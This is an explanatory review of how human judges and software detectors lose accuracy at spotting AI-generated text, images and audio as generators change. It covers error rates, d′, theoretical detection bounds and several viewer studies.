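# How quickly the signs of AI-generated content stop working, for people and for detectors

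## What detection cues are and how their accuracy is measured

AI-generated content is text, images, video or sound that a machine-learning model, called the generator, has produced. When nobody has labelled the content, teachers, editors and platforms try to infer its origin from cues, which are features that a person or program uses to judge whether a machine made it. Developers release new generators every few months, and a cue found in one generator's output may be absent from its successor's. The main question is whether cues lose their value steadily over time or abruptly when a particular model comes out. Researchers measure the accuracy of these judgements in several ways, which can give very different impressions of the same decline.

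### Cues people use and cues detectors learn

People mostly name cues they can point to. In Laubrock's *Represented but misread* (2026), psychology students picked out dashes, lists of exactly three items and effusive closing sentences in machine-written German newspaper articles. Mismatched earrings were long a good sign of a generated portrait. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found them in more than half of the earring-wearing faces from three older generators, but in none from GPT-5's image generator. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) mentions intonation as a cue for voices, because too little or too much variation in pitch makes a voice sound robotic.

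People can also rely on a cue that does not work. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), 172 people judged whether voices were real or cloned, then reported which attributes they had used. Listeners who relied on inflection called more voices real but were no more accurate. Those who relied on breathing were slightly more accurate. Psychologists distinguish a cue's validity (how well it tracks the truth) from its use (how much weight people give it). A new generator can make a cue invalid while people continue to use it.

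A detector is software that scores how likely an item is to be AI-generated. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024) distinguishes trained detectors from zero-shot ones. Developers build a trained detector by giving a program labelled human and machine examples until its scores separate the two. A zero-shot detector needs no training on labelled examples and typically uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to the words of a text. Developers don't have to list the cues for either kind, and nobody may know which cues a trained detector uses until someone investigates. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues, 2026) examines three speech detectors with similar error rates by locating the moments in 100 recordings that most affected each score. One detector responded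 to unusually clean silence, another to individual sounds such as "s", and the third to word endings that lacked natural reverberation.

An image detector can learn cues that are specific to one family of generator. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other, one that produces images and one that learns to tell them from photographs. Most GANs enlarge a small grid of numbers into a full picture, which leaves regular peaks in the picture's frequency spectrum, as *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022) explains. These peaks are invisible to the eye. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and makes a new one by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up step by step. *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (Ricker, Damm and colleagues, 2022) found no such grid-like traces in diffusion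 images, which instead tended to have too little energy at the highest frequencies.

Some current detectors of diffusion images use traces in the low and middle frequencies and make little use of visible mistakes, according to *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026). People tend to look for errors of meaning or physics, such as an object that makes no sense or a shadow in the wrong place. A new generator may therefore fool people but not a detector, or the reverse.

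### Thresholds and the two error rates

A detector gives each item a score and flags it as AI-generated if the score is above a set threshold. The true positive rate is the share of AI-generated items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-made items that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) defines the rates this way, then analyzes how well any detector can perform in theory.

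The choice of threshold can greatly change a detector's false positive rate. *Who Writes What* (2025) lists these rates for GLTR, an early detector that looks for statistical regularities in word choice. GLTR flagged 99.3% of human texts as AI-generated at a threshold of 0.5, 21.0% at 0.75, and only 0.05% at 0.95. A true positive rate therefore means little unless the false positive rate is reported with it.

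Researchers usually fix the false positive rate in advance. They score a large set of items known to be made by people, then set the threshold so that only a small share, for example 1%, score above it. Old material works well for this because it predates capable language models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses web pages from 2019 to 2021, so any page flagged as AI-generated is a false positive. The rate is kept low because of the harm in accusing someone who wrote their own essay or paper.

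### Sensitivity and response bias

Moving the threshold from strict to lenient traces a curve of true positive rates against false positive rates. The area under that curve, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen AI-generated item scores higher than a randomly chosen human-made one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

People usually answer "real" or "AI" and give no score. For them, researchers use two measures from signal detection theory. The theory assumes that each item produces some amount of evidence in the judge's mind, and that the judge answers "AI" when the evidence passes a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the average evidence for AI items and for real ones, in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the judge's general tendency towards one answer, whatever the item. Let H be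 the share of AI items that the judge calls AI, F the share of real items that the judge calls AI, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

and a positive c means a leaning towards "real". (Ivory and colleagues treat the human item as the signal, which reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ alone.)

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 AI models that can process images on 198 portraits. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 96% of the AI portraits as AI, but also 68% of the real photographs. Llama 4 Maverick labelled only 18% of the AI portraits and under 2% of the photographs as AI. The formula gives a d′ of about 1.3 for both models, so they were about equally able to tell the two kinds of image apart. They differed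 almost entirely in c, which was −1.10 for Claude Opus 4.8 and +1.45 for Llama 4 Maverick.

People and models can also have similar accuracy but differ in sensitivity (d′). Claude Fable 5 scored 88.6% and adults in their twenties scored 88.5%, but the model's d′ was 3.4 and theirs was roughly 2.4. The model was barely more accurate despite its higher sensitivity because it mislabeled 23% of the real photographs as AI-generated.

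The same split helps in judging courses that teach people to spot AI images, since a course might only make people more suspicious. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports a gain of 0.36 in d′ and no significant change in c, which suggests that the analysts got better at telling AI images from real ones.

An unbiased judge who sees equal numbers of real and AI items should be right with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. A d′ of 2.4 then means 88% accuracy. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), people judging AI video had an average d′ of 0.66, for which the formula gives 63% accuracy; their actual accuracy was 62%.

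When the evidence follows normal curves of equal width, d′ = √2 × z(AUC), so either measure can be calculated from the other. Laubrock uses this relation to measure the sensitivity of language models. Sensitivity is negative when AUC is below 0.5. In Laubrock's pilot work, GPT-5.4-mini's confidence ratings for German chat messages gave an AUC between 0.20 and 0.34, which means the model responded to some cue but tended to rate the human messages as more machine-like than the machine ones.

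### What it means for a detector to go stale

A cue or detector goes stale when the same judge, whether a person or a detector, catches fewer AI-generated items after the generator changes, at the same false positive rate. The clearest example is a frozen detector, which its makers train once and never update. Human judges fit this definition only roughly because people learn between experiments.

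Many failures fall outside this definition. In *ARB*, by Perrone and Romano (2026), the detector Fast-DetectGPT caught 91.2% of text that language models wrote from scratch, but only 30.8% of human text that the same models had rewritten, both at a 1% false positive rate. Neither the detector nor the generators had changed, so age did not cause the drop. Distribution shift is the broader term for any difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is now used on. A new generator can cause it, and so can heavy audio compression, which led all three speech detectors that Staněk and colleagues examined to flag genuine recordings.

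A worked example shows how staleness appears in the different measures. Suppose that a detector's scores for human and AI items follow normal curves of the same width, with the AI curve centred d′ standard deviations higher. A false positive rate of 1% puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the human average. The share of AI items caught is then Φ(d′ − 2.33), and the AUC is Φ(d′/√2). Now suppose that successive generators come closer to human work, so that d′ shrinks while the threshold stays fixed.

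| d′ | AUC | AI items caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% |

When d′ falls from 3 to 2, the AUC drops by only 0.06, but the share of AI text caught at the strict threshold halves. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones too lenient for any school or journal to accept. The strict threshold lies far out in the tail of the human curve, where a modest shift of the AI curve greatly changes the share caught.

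Real detectors can catch less machine text than this model predicts. Tufts and colleagues report a detector with an AUC of 0.89 on one task that caught under 20% of the machine text at a 1% false positive rate. Two equal normal curves with that AUC would give about 28%. In practice, the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate is the more useful measure, and it can't safely be inferred from the AUC.

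A detector can fail at its old threshold while still separating fakes from genuine items well. Staněk and colleagues replaced most of the silence in their test recordings with an average of genuine silence. AASIST, the detector that relied on silence, then accepted 99.99% of the fakes at its original threshold, up from 4%. But its equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of mistake are equally common) rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%. All the scores had moved towards "genuine", and false alarms had nearly vanished as well. The detector's bias had changed more than its sensitivity, so moving the threshold would fix most of the problem, whereas a loss of sensitivity would require new cues.

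### How many flags are correct

Someone who receives a flag usually wants to know how likely it is that this particular item is AI-generated. Neither error rate answers that alone, because the answer also depends on how common AI content is. If p is the share of AI-generated items, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

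*Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of 10,000 essays, 1% of them AI-generated, and a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. The detector correctly flags 95 AI-generated essays and wrongly flags 495 human-written ones, so only about 16% of its flags are right.

As a detector goes stale, the true positive rate in the formula falls. In a set of 10,000 items, of which 5% are AI-generated, a detector with a 1% false positive rate wrongly flags 95 of the 9,500 human items, whichever generator people are using. At a true positive rate of 95%, it also flags 475 of the 500 AI items, so about 83% of its 570 flags are correct. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports a true positive rate of 3.8% just after one model release. At that rate, the detector flags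 only 19 of the AI items, and about 17% of its 114 flags are correct.

The false positive rate is the same in both cases, so no test on old human writing, however large, would reveal the problem. The operator sees fewer flags, which could equally mean that fewer people are using AI.

The 5% in this example is plausible. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) estimates that 4.36% of 2,909 English articles created in August 2024 contained significant AI-generated content, using thresholds that flag at most 1% of older articles. The detectors GPTZero and Binoculars flagged 156 and 96 of the new articles, respectively, with 45 in common. They flagged 39 and 31 of the older articles, with none in common.

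When two detectors both flag a text, that is therefore strong evidence that it is AI-generated, at least where their mistakes on human writing are unrelated. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* also finds unrelated mistakes, on a far larger scale. Two detectors both flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million old pages in English, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. But AI text that is easy for one detector to identify tends to be easy for the other, so a second detector does more to prevent false accusations than to catch text from a generator that the first one misses.

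### Three ways to measure age

The simplest measure of a detector's age is calendar time, the number of months between its training and the release of the generator whose output it must now detect. This is useful for planning, such as setting a rule to retrain every year, but later generators are not always harder to recognise. Guo and colleagues tested 524 people, each on faces from one of five generators. Before any training, people judging single images were right about 57% of the time with StyleGAN2, a GAN from 2020, and about 89% of the time with Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion model from 2024.

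Another measure is the number of generators released since a detector was last checked. Nakajima and Mizuno prefer this to elapsed time for judging whether the check still applies. Similar periods can bring very different numbers of releases. In their list of models still available in September 2026, the next OpenAI version after GPT-4 came ten months later, but eight versions came out in the ten and a half months from August 2025. A simple count gives each release equal weight, though some new models write much like their predecessors.

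Distance is the measure that takes this into account: how much the new generator's output differs from the output of generators already known. For text, Nakajima and Mizuno count how often each word occurs in two models' rewrites of the same scientific abstracts, which gives two frequency distributions, P and Q. They average these into a distribution M and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

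where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical word frequencies to 1 for no words in common. Across 253 pairs of models, the larger the divergence, the less a detector trained on one model caught of the other's text (a rank correlation of −0.85).

Each measure implies a different pattern of failure. If accuracy depends on calendar time, a frozen detector should decline smoothly. If it depends on the number of releases, the detector should lose a similar amount with each one. If it depends on distance, the detector might work for years and then fail at a single release, while a new model that writes like a known one would not reduce its accuracy. Nobody can measure distance until the new generator is out and someone has collected samples of its output. Until developers have also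 retrained the detector on such samples, the new generator's images may go unrecognised, a period that *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) calls a "zero-day" window.

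## Why a cue that once worked stops working

A cue is useful while AI-generated and human-made content differ on it and the person or detector judging the content has the direction of the difference right. These conditions can fail in at least five ways. Some can ruin a detector on the day a new generator is released. One acts slowly, as human writers change their habits, and another has little to do with the generator's age.

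### Five routes

The simplest reason a cue stops working is that generators improve. Developers train a better model, and a mistake the old one made disappears. Mismatched earrings disappeared this way between the older face generators and GPT-5's. Developers don't have to target earrings, because a model that imitates photographs more closely gets many small details right at once. The same applies to cues that only software can detect. *Beyond Artifacts* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) measures how far the average generated image lies from the average real one in a detector's internal features, and reports that this distance often shrinks for generators it wasn't trained on.

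A new architecture can also replace one set of traces with another. A detector that relies on the frequency peaks in GAN images would miss diffusion images, which lack them, even if the new images differed from photographs just as much as the old ones did. Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025), in *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection*, call this "generative distribution drift" and apply a standard bound to it. A detector's error on a new generator is at most the sum of three terms: its error on the old one, half of a measure of the difference between the old and new data, and the combined error of the best single detector for both. The second term can grow even if machine text remains as different from human text as it was before.

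Cues that stop working this way should fail suddenly, with stable periods between failures. Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025), in *AI-GenBench*, collected images from 36 generators released between 2017 and 2024. They argue that related generators tend to leave similar traces, so detection becomes difficult when a completely new architecture appears.

On the third route, someone removes a flaw because it has become known. Developers can train against it, and users can edit it out or ask the model to avoid it. This may partly explain the rise and fall of some favourite chatbot words. *When Detection Fails* (2025) gives an example of how thoroughly tuning can remove familiar cues. People in the experiment expected AI-written tweets to be formal, grammatical and generic, with too many emojis and hashtags. These expectations helped them judge tweets from an untuned model, with 61.2%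 accuracy, but misled them when a model was tuned to write like human users, and accuracy fell to 53.9%. Even a detector trained on the most evasive tuned model's output lost nearly 30 percentage points of accuracy on it.

Human-made content can change too. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares essays that people wrote with and without a language model. Essays written with a model had 50% fewer pronouns and, according to the paper, shifted from personal experience towards impersonal argument. It is less clear how much people pick up from models when they write alone. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) studied real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that, during these conversations, people adapted to the model's style about as much as they would to another person's, while ChatGPT adapted far more to theirs.

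When people start to write more like AI, a detector with a fixed threshold may catch as much AI text as before but wrongly flag more human writing. Setting the threshold on old human writing wouldn't prevent this, because that writing can't contain habits people acquired later.

The last way a cue stops working is through ordinary sharing. Apps compress and resize pictures, and users crop them, add filters and take screenshots. Liu and colleagues treat this as a chain of operations and find that the longer the chain, the less the frequency spectra of real and generated images differ. Pellegrini and colleagues put their test images through compression, blurring, added noise, resizing and cropping, which disrupt most of the noise patterns in generated images but leave pictures that people would still share. A trace that is intact in the original file may therefore be missing from a copy that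 has passed through several group chats. This isn't staleness in the strict sense, because it can happen without any change in the generator.

Of the five causes, only the removal of a known flaw requires someone who wants the flaw gone, and that person may not be trying to evade detection. A developer might remove a mannerism because customers find it irritating. The other four can happen without an opponent, though an opponent can exploit them, for example by deliberately taking a screenshot. Paraphrasing also takes little effort. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports that running text from GPT-2, an early language model, through a small paraphrasing program lowered the AUC of the detector DetectGPT from 0.965 to 0.598. Deliberate evasion is central to spam and malware filtering, but detectors of AI content would become less accurate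 over time even if nobody tried to evade them.

### The limit set by overlap

Retraining can repair a detector that has learned the wrong traces, but it can't help where human and machine output have become the same. Sadasivan and colleagues used the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of output to set a limit on how well any detector can perform.

Suppose that all texts came in three styles. People write 50% of their texts in a plain style, 30% in an ornate one and 20% in a chatty one, while a language model writes 20% plain, 30% ornate and 50% chatty. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap, for any group of styles, between the share of the model's texts that fall in the group and the share of people's texts that do. The chatty style alone gives the largest gap here, 50% against 20%, so TV is 0.3. TV is also the part of the two distributions that doesn't overlap,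 which is 30% here because they overlap by 70% (20 + 30 + 20). It ranges from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources that never produce the same text.

A detector in effect chooses such a group, namely the texts that it flags. Its true positive rate therefore can't exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. In a graph of the first rate against the second, the best imaginable curve starts at a height of TV, climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, and stays there. The area under that line gives the bound:

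AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Most AI items any detector can catch at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |

The right-hand column follows from the same argument and is the stricter of the two. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that a detector needs a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.89 to catch 90% of AI text while flagging only 1% of human text. This means the distributions of AI and human text can overlap by at most 11%.

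These are upper limits, and the best real detector may fall well short of them. The two normal curves in the earlier worked example, which are equally wide and have a d′ of 2, have a TV of 0.68. The bound therefore limits the AUC to 0.95 and the true positive rate to 69% at a 1% false positive rate, but the actual values are 0.92 and 37%.

The bound also shows which failures retraining can fix. A change in the generator's architecture may leave TV unchanged, and then a detector trained on the new traces can do as well as the old one did. But compression, like any processing applied equally to real and generated images, can lower TV and never raise it, so no amount of training will recover a trace that is completely gone from a picture.

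### Many samples or only one

When the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is small, the bound keeps any detector close to chance, but it applies to one text at a time. Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the bound is often too pessimistic, because enough independent samples from the same source make detection possible if the two distributions differ at all.

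In the example of the three styles, one chatty text is weak evidence, since people write chatty texts too. But in 100 posts, a person would write about 20 chatty ones and the model about 50, so a rule that flags accounts with more than 35 will seldom be wrong. The general proof uses the same kind of rule. It is based on the group of texts on which the two sources differ most, and the cut-off is halfway between the numbers of samples expected in that group from each source. The chance that the actual count falls on the wrong side of the cut-off shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows.

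If δ is the TV for a single text and ε is the desired AUC, the proof arrives at a sample size of

n ≥ (1/δ²) × ln[2/(1 − ε)]

Reaching an AUC of 0.95 requires about 92 texts when the distance δ is 0.2 and about 369 when it is 0.1. Halving the distance quadruples the number of texts needed.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tried this on real text, and a simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two passages from the same source instead of one. If scores for human and AI text followed normal curves of equal width, a second independent passage would raise the AUC only to about 0.81, so the pairs may have given the classifier some other advantage. But the direction of the effect is clear, because longer passages helped all the detectors they tested, even after paraphrasing had lowered the scores.

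The reply works best for a social media account suspected of being a bot, which may have thousands of posts, or for a website that publishes many articles. Such samples are rarely independent, because posts on one topic resemble each other. Chakraborty and colleagues allow for this with a second formula, in which stronger dependence raises the number of samples required. The samples must also share an origin, so the proof doesn't apply as it stands if a person writes half of an account's posts and a model writes the rest. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, a 2023 survey by Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, concludes that how much text is available from one source depends on the application.

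A teacher judging one essay has a single sample, as does an editor judging one photograph from a stranger. A longer essay contains more evidence, and the extra text can't make the best possible detector worse. But *Who Wrote This?* notes that the error need not approach zero as the text grows, unless human and machine writing keep differing in the added part. Unlike a detector, the teacher can also get new evidence by asking the student questions.

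Single essays pose another problem because the teacher usually doesn't know how the student writes. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) uses a separate distribution for each student's writing instead of one for all human writing. Suppose 10% of students write so much like a model that the total variation distance between their writing and the model's is only 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must then flag at least 75% of the honest essays by those students, and so at least 7.5% of honest essays overall. If the university instead caps the false positive rate at 1% for every student, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays. Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

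*Who Wrote This?* recounts a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged as AI-generated, on average, 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the same essays, the rate fell to 11.6%. The detectors were apparently responding to predictable wording, which is common both in machine text and in writing by people with a limited vocabulary. But other researchers built detectors specifically for essays from one standardised exam, the GRE, and reported that these separated human from machine writing almost perfectly, with no sign of a disadvantage for non-native writers.

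Differences among writers limit a detector even if generators never change, so they don't explain why cues stop working. But if human and machine writing converge, the first people a detector can't safely judge will be those who already write most like a model.

### What the bound leaves open

The formula links accuracy to TV but doesn't include time, so forecasting accuracy would require measuring TV year by year. That is extremely hard for text, because there are far too many possible texts for any sample to cover. Even if TV fell steadily, a detector could appear to work well for years and then fail, because the highest possible AUC drops faster as TV gets smaller. It drops by about 0.1 when TV falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and by nearly 0.2 when TV falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

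The formula also doesn't show whether TV is falling. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced models produce text closer to human text, and they tested this in two ways. They trained small networks of different sizes on artificial three-token sequences, for which they could calculate TV exactly. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 with the kind of web text it was trained on, after sorting the vocabulary into five groups to make the calculation manageable. Larger models had a smaller TV in both tests. But these models were trained only to imitate text, and the chatbots most people use have had further training.

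Developers turn a "base" model into an assistant through further training, called post-training, which rewards helpful and polished answers. This can make the output better but less human. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their post-trained versions the same openings of human texts and kept continuations of similar length. The detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base ones. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively.

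Those gaps probably exaggerate the difference in distance, because companies build detectors to catch chatbot output and may not have trained them on much base-model text. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) offers a fairer comparison because its detector was trained on text from all eight variants of a model. The detector was still least accurate on the base version, but it scored 97.33% there, compared with 100% on some post-trained versions. A detector trained on base-model text can therefore recognise it quite well.

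Measurements that don't use detectors also suggest that post-training moves models further from human writing. Anand and colleagues also counted how much of each continuation matched, word for word, a large collection of text from before 2023. Post-trained models had less overlap than base models in all five kinds of writing, from news to fiction. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found that training models to follow instructions significantly widened the gap between model and human writing in how predictable the wording was, in 18 to 20 of 22 comparisons. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), an old base model, davinci-002, matched human style well on a measure where most other models failed.

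Some researchers nevertheless expect AI text to converge with human text. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) calls this convergence "the intended goal of LLM training" and detection a passing phase. That describes base-model training fairly well, since base models are trained to predict human text, but it fits post-training poorly. Chakraborty and colleagues observe that a model that helps weak writers may have a better distribution of text than those writers' own, and therefore a different one.

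But *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) points out that nothing prevents the distance between AI and human writing from shrinking. The tuned tweets show that further training can move a model closer to human writing or further from it, depending on what developers and users reward. The distance could grow with one release and shrink with the next, so a newer and more capable model may be easier to detect than its predecessor.

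## Visible flaws people look for in images and video

Advice on spotting AI images mostly lists mistakes to look for, such as the wrong number of fingers, garbled text on background signs, and shadows that fall in the wrong place. The dates when these flaws became known and stopped being reliable signs are approximate, because a flaw can become rare in one company's images while still common in another's.

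### When the flaws appeared and faded

In 2018, researchers at the University at Albany pointed out that people hardly blinked in face-swap videos, in which software puts one person's face on another's body. The software had learned from photographs that rarely showed closed eyes. Face-swap videos with blinking appeared soon afterwards.

Mismatched eyes and badly drawn teeth seem to have faded and then come back. By 2022 they gave untrained viewers little help with the best GAN portraits. Nightingale and Farid measured 48.2% accuracy that year, according to *What you see is not what you get anymore* (Högemann, Betke and Thomas, 2025). But diffusion models made such mistakes again. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues list shiny eyes, an empty gaze and teeth that overlap the mouth among the flaws of images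 they made for a 2024 experiment. It is unclear when these flaws stopped being useful for diffusion images.

Malformed hands were already a familiar sign in March 2023, when AI pictures of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket and Donald Trump under arrest went viral. Kamali and colleagues point to distorted hands in those pictures. *Detecting Origin Attribution for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) still named hands and lettering as places where AI images tend to go wrong. In *Can You Spot an AI Generated Image?*, Furze (2026) says the major models improved noticeably in late 2024 and bets that by January 2026 the average viewer could no longer tell. Furze's evidence is an online game that hundreds of thousands of people have tried and only a few have finished with 10 out of 10. That standard is demanding, because someone who is right 80% of the time would get a perfect score in only about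 one game in nine.

Garbled lettering became less common at different times in different image generators. Högemann and colleagues left images with text out of an April 2025 survey because the five models they had chosen handled text poorly. But they also report that OpenAI's 4o image model, released that year, wrote coherent text. So in 2025 a garbled shop sign was still good evidence of AI, but a legible one no longer suggested a photograph. Many visible flaws probably become less useful in this way, so that viewers who rely on them miss more AI images but don't necessarily mistake more photographs for AI images.

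Wrong shadows also appear in the viral pictures of March 2023. Such errors were already uncommon in the more convincing images of 2024. Kamali and colleagues examined the 218 AI images that viewers had caught less than 80% of the time and found that only 20 broke the laws of physics. In the 2025 survey by Högemann and colleagues, light and shadow still accounted for 59 of the 576 reasons viewers gave for calling an AI image artificial, and perspective accounted for 10.

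Texture, a broader cue that includes waxy skin, has stayed useful for longer. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested people between August 2025 and January 2026 on portraits from two leading generators. Phone users who said they had judged by texture scored 4 percentage points higher than those who hadn't, after adjustment for age, sex and other cues. Those who said they had judged by a painting-like look scored 2.4 points higher. In the much smaller group on computers, no cue made a reliable difference.

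### How accurate viewers are with still images

The largest of these experiments ran on a public website from February to August 2024 and collected 749,828 judgements from 50,444 people. For its main phase, Kamali and colleagues made over 3,000 images with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. They kept 450 that didn't look artificial at first glance and mixed them with 149 photographs. Viewers correctly labelled 76% of the AI images and 74% of the photographs (a d′ of about 1.35). These averages leave out 68 AI images and four photographs that over 90% of viewers got right, so accuracy on the full set was slightly higher.

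After a viewer's first five images, the website varied the viewing time at random. People recognized 72% of AI images in one second, 77% in five, 80% in ten and 82% in twenty. They did worse than chance on 43% of the AI images when they had one second to look, and on 17% when they had unlimited time.

In a second phase, Kamali and colleagues took 39 of their chosen images and generated at least 11 new ones from each prompt, without discarding any. The chosen images were harder to recognise as AI-generated than 84% of the new ones. When only 30–50% of viewers had caught the original, viewers caught the new images more often, by an average of 31 percentage points. Part of that gap comes from sorting the originals by how well they had already fooled people, but for Firefly and Stable Diffusion the average gap was still 17 to 19 points.

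Other experiments give very different figures. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, reports that over 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements in Microsoft's "Real or Not" quiz and were right 62% of the time. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports 54% accuracy among 165 people tested on Midjourney v7 pictures of men and women. Kim and Kim's 1,664 participants were right 85.2% of the time with portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3.

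By date, accuracy in these results drops from about 75% in 2024 to 54% in 2025, then jumps to 85%, largely because the studies used different images. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results, reasoning that people who share AI pictures do the same. Kim and Kim used a narrower task, in which every image was a portrait and viewers first practised on four examples with feedback. In a follow-up, Kim and colleagues suggest that this clean set-up may explain the high score, but that people may also be learning to recognise AI images as they see more of them.

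Subject matter also complicates the comparison. Microsoft's players did best with portraits and struggled with landscapes. But Högemann and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Cooke and colleagues in which viewers scored 46.6% on faces and 54.4% on landscapes. Kamali and colleagues found close-up portraits harder than full-length figures or posed groups, which have more places for errors to appear.

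Accuracy also varies with participants' age. In Kim and Kim's data, average accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to about 66% among those in their sixties. A study of mostly students could therefore report much higher accuracy than a study of older people using the same images.

The Midjourney results allow a slightly closer comparison. Viewers recognised 76% of the portraits from versions 5 and 6 in the 2024 experiment, but only 52% of Pavão's version 7 images. Pavão's participants took 7.3 seconds per image on average, so haste is unlikely to explain the lower rate. Version 7 images may be harder to recognise, but Pavão may also have been stricter in choosing images.

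People also scored low in earlier studies, when bad hands and garbled text were supposed to make AI images easy to spot. In *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), people correctly identified 66.9% of photographs and about 56% of AI images. Cheriton School of Computer Science's *Cheriton researchers find that survey participants duped by AI-generated images* (2024) reports that 260 people were wrong nearly 40% of the time with images from Stable Diffusion and DALL-E.

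Pooling the studies doesn't reveal a trend. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies of still faces with 13,197 participants and found an average accuracy of 56.1%. Results varied widely, and publication year was one of several study features that affected them. *As good as chance* covered 56 papers and 86,155 participants across images, video, audio and text, and found that people performed at chance level. These averages mix old and new generators, so they are a poor guide to how well people detect the output of any one generator.

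### Comparable people on successive generators

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows images that four models released between 2022 and 2025 produced from the same prompt for a picture of a person explaining a diagram of cell division. The pictures become much more realistic, but they don't show how often viewers would be fooled.

Three surveys by the market-research company Conjointly come closer to a proper test. In each, a new sample of about 300 US adults tried to separate photographs from AI images. The reports are *What do consumers think of generative AI in marketing?* (Chow, 2023), *Can consumers spot AI and real photos in 2024?* (Lee, 2024) and *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?* (Lee, 2025). The d′ values in the table are calculated from the two average accuracies.

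| | June 2023 | October 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Midjourney v4 | FLUX.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Photographs + AI images | 5 + 5 | 7 + 7 | 6 + 6 |
| AI images correct | 56% | 48% | 52% |
| Photographs correct | 57% | 51% | 49% |
| Approximate d′ | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| People confident they can tell | 31% | 42% | 42% |

Sensitivity was low at the start and had disappeared by the second survey, while confidence rose. This is the best evidence here for a real decline among ordinary viewers. But the first two surveys were 16 months apart, so they can't show whether the drop was gradual or sudden. Accuracy also couldn't fall much below chance with later generators unless people began to find generated images more real than photographs.

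The decline may also be partly due to the choice of pictures. The company used new subjects each time, from a picnic and a toddler in 2023 to Venice and an Italian lakeside town in 2025. 74% of people recognised the AI version of the lakeside town, and without that picture the 2025 average for AI images would be 48% instead of 52%.

Conjointly also stresses that the share of people who got at least 70% of the images right fell from 25% to 10% between the first two surveys. That comparison is misleading, because a score of 70% is easier to reach by luck on a shorter test. If everyone guessed, 17% of people would reach 70% with ten images, but only 9% would with fourteen.

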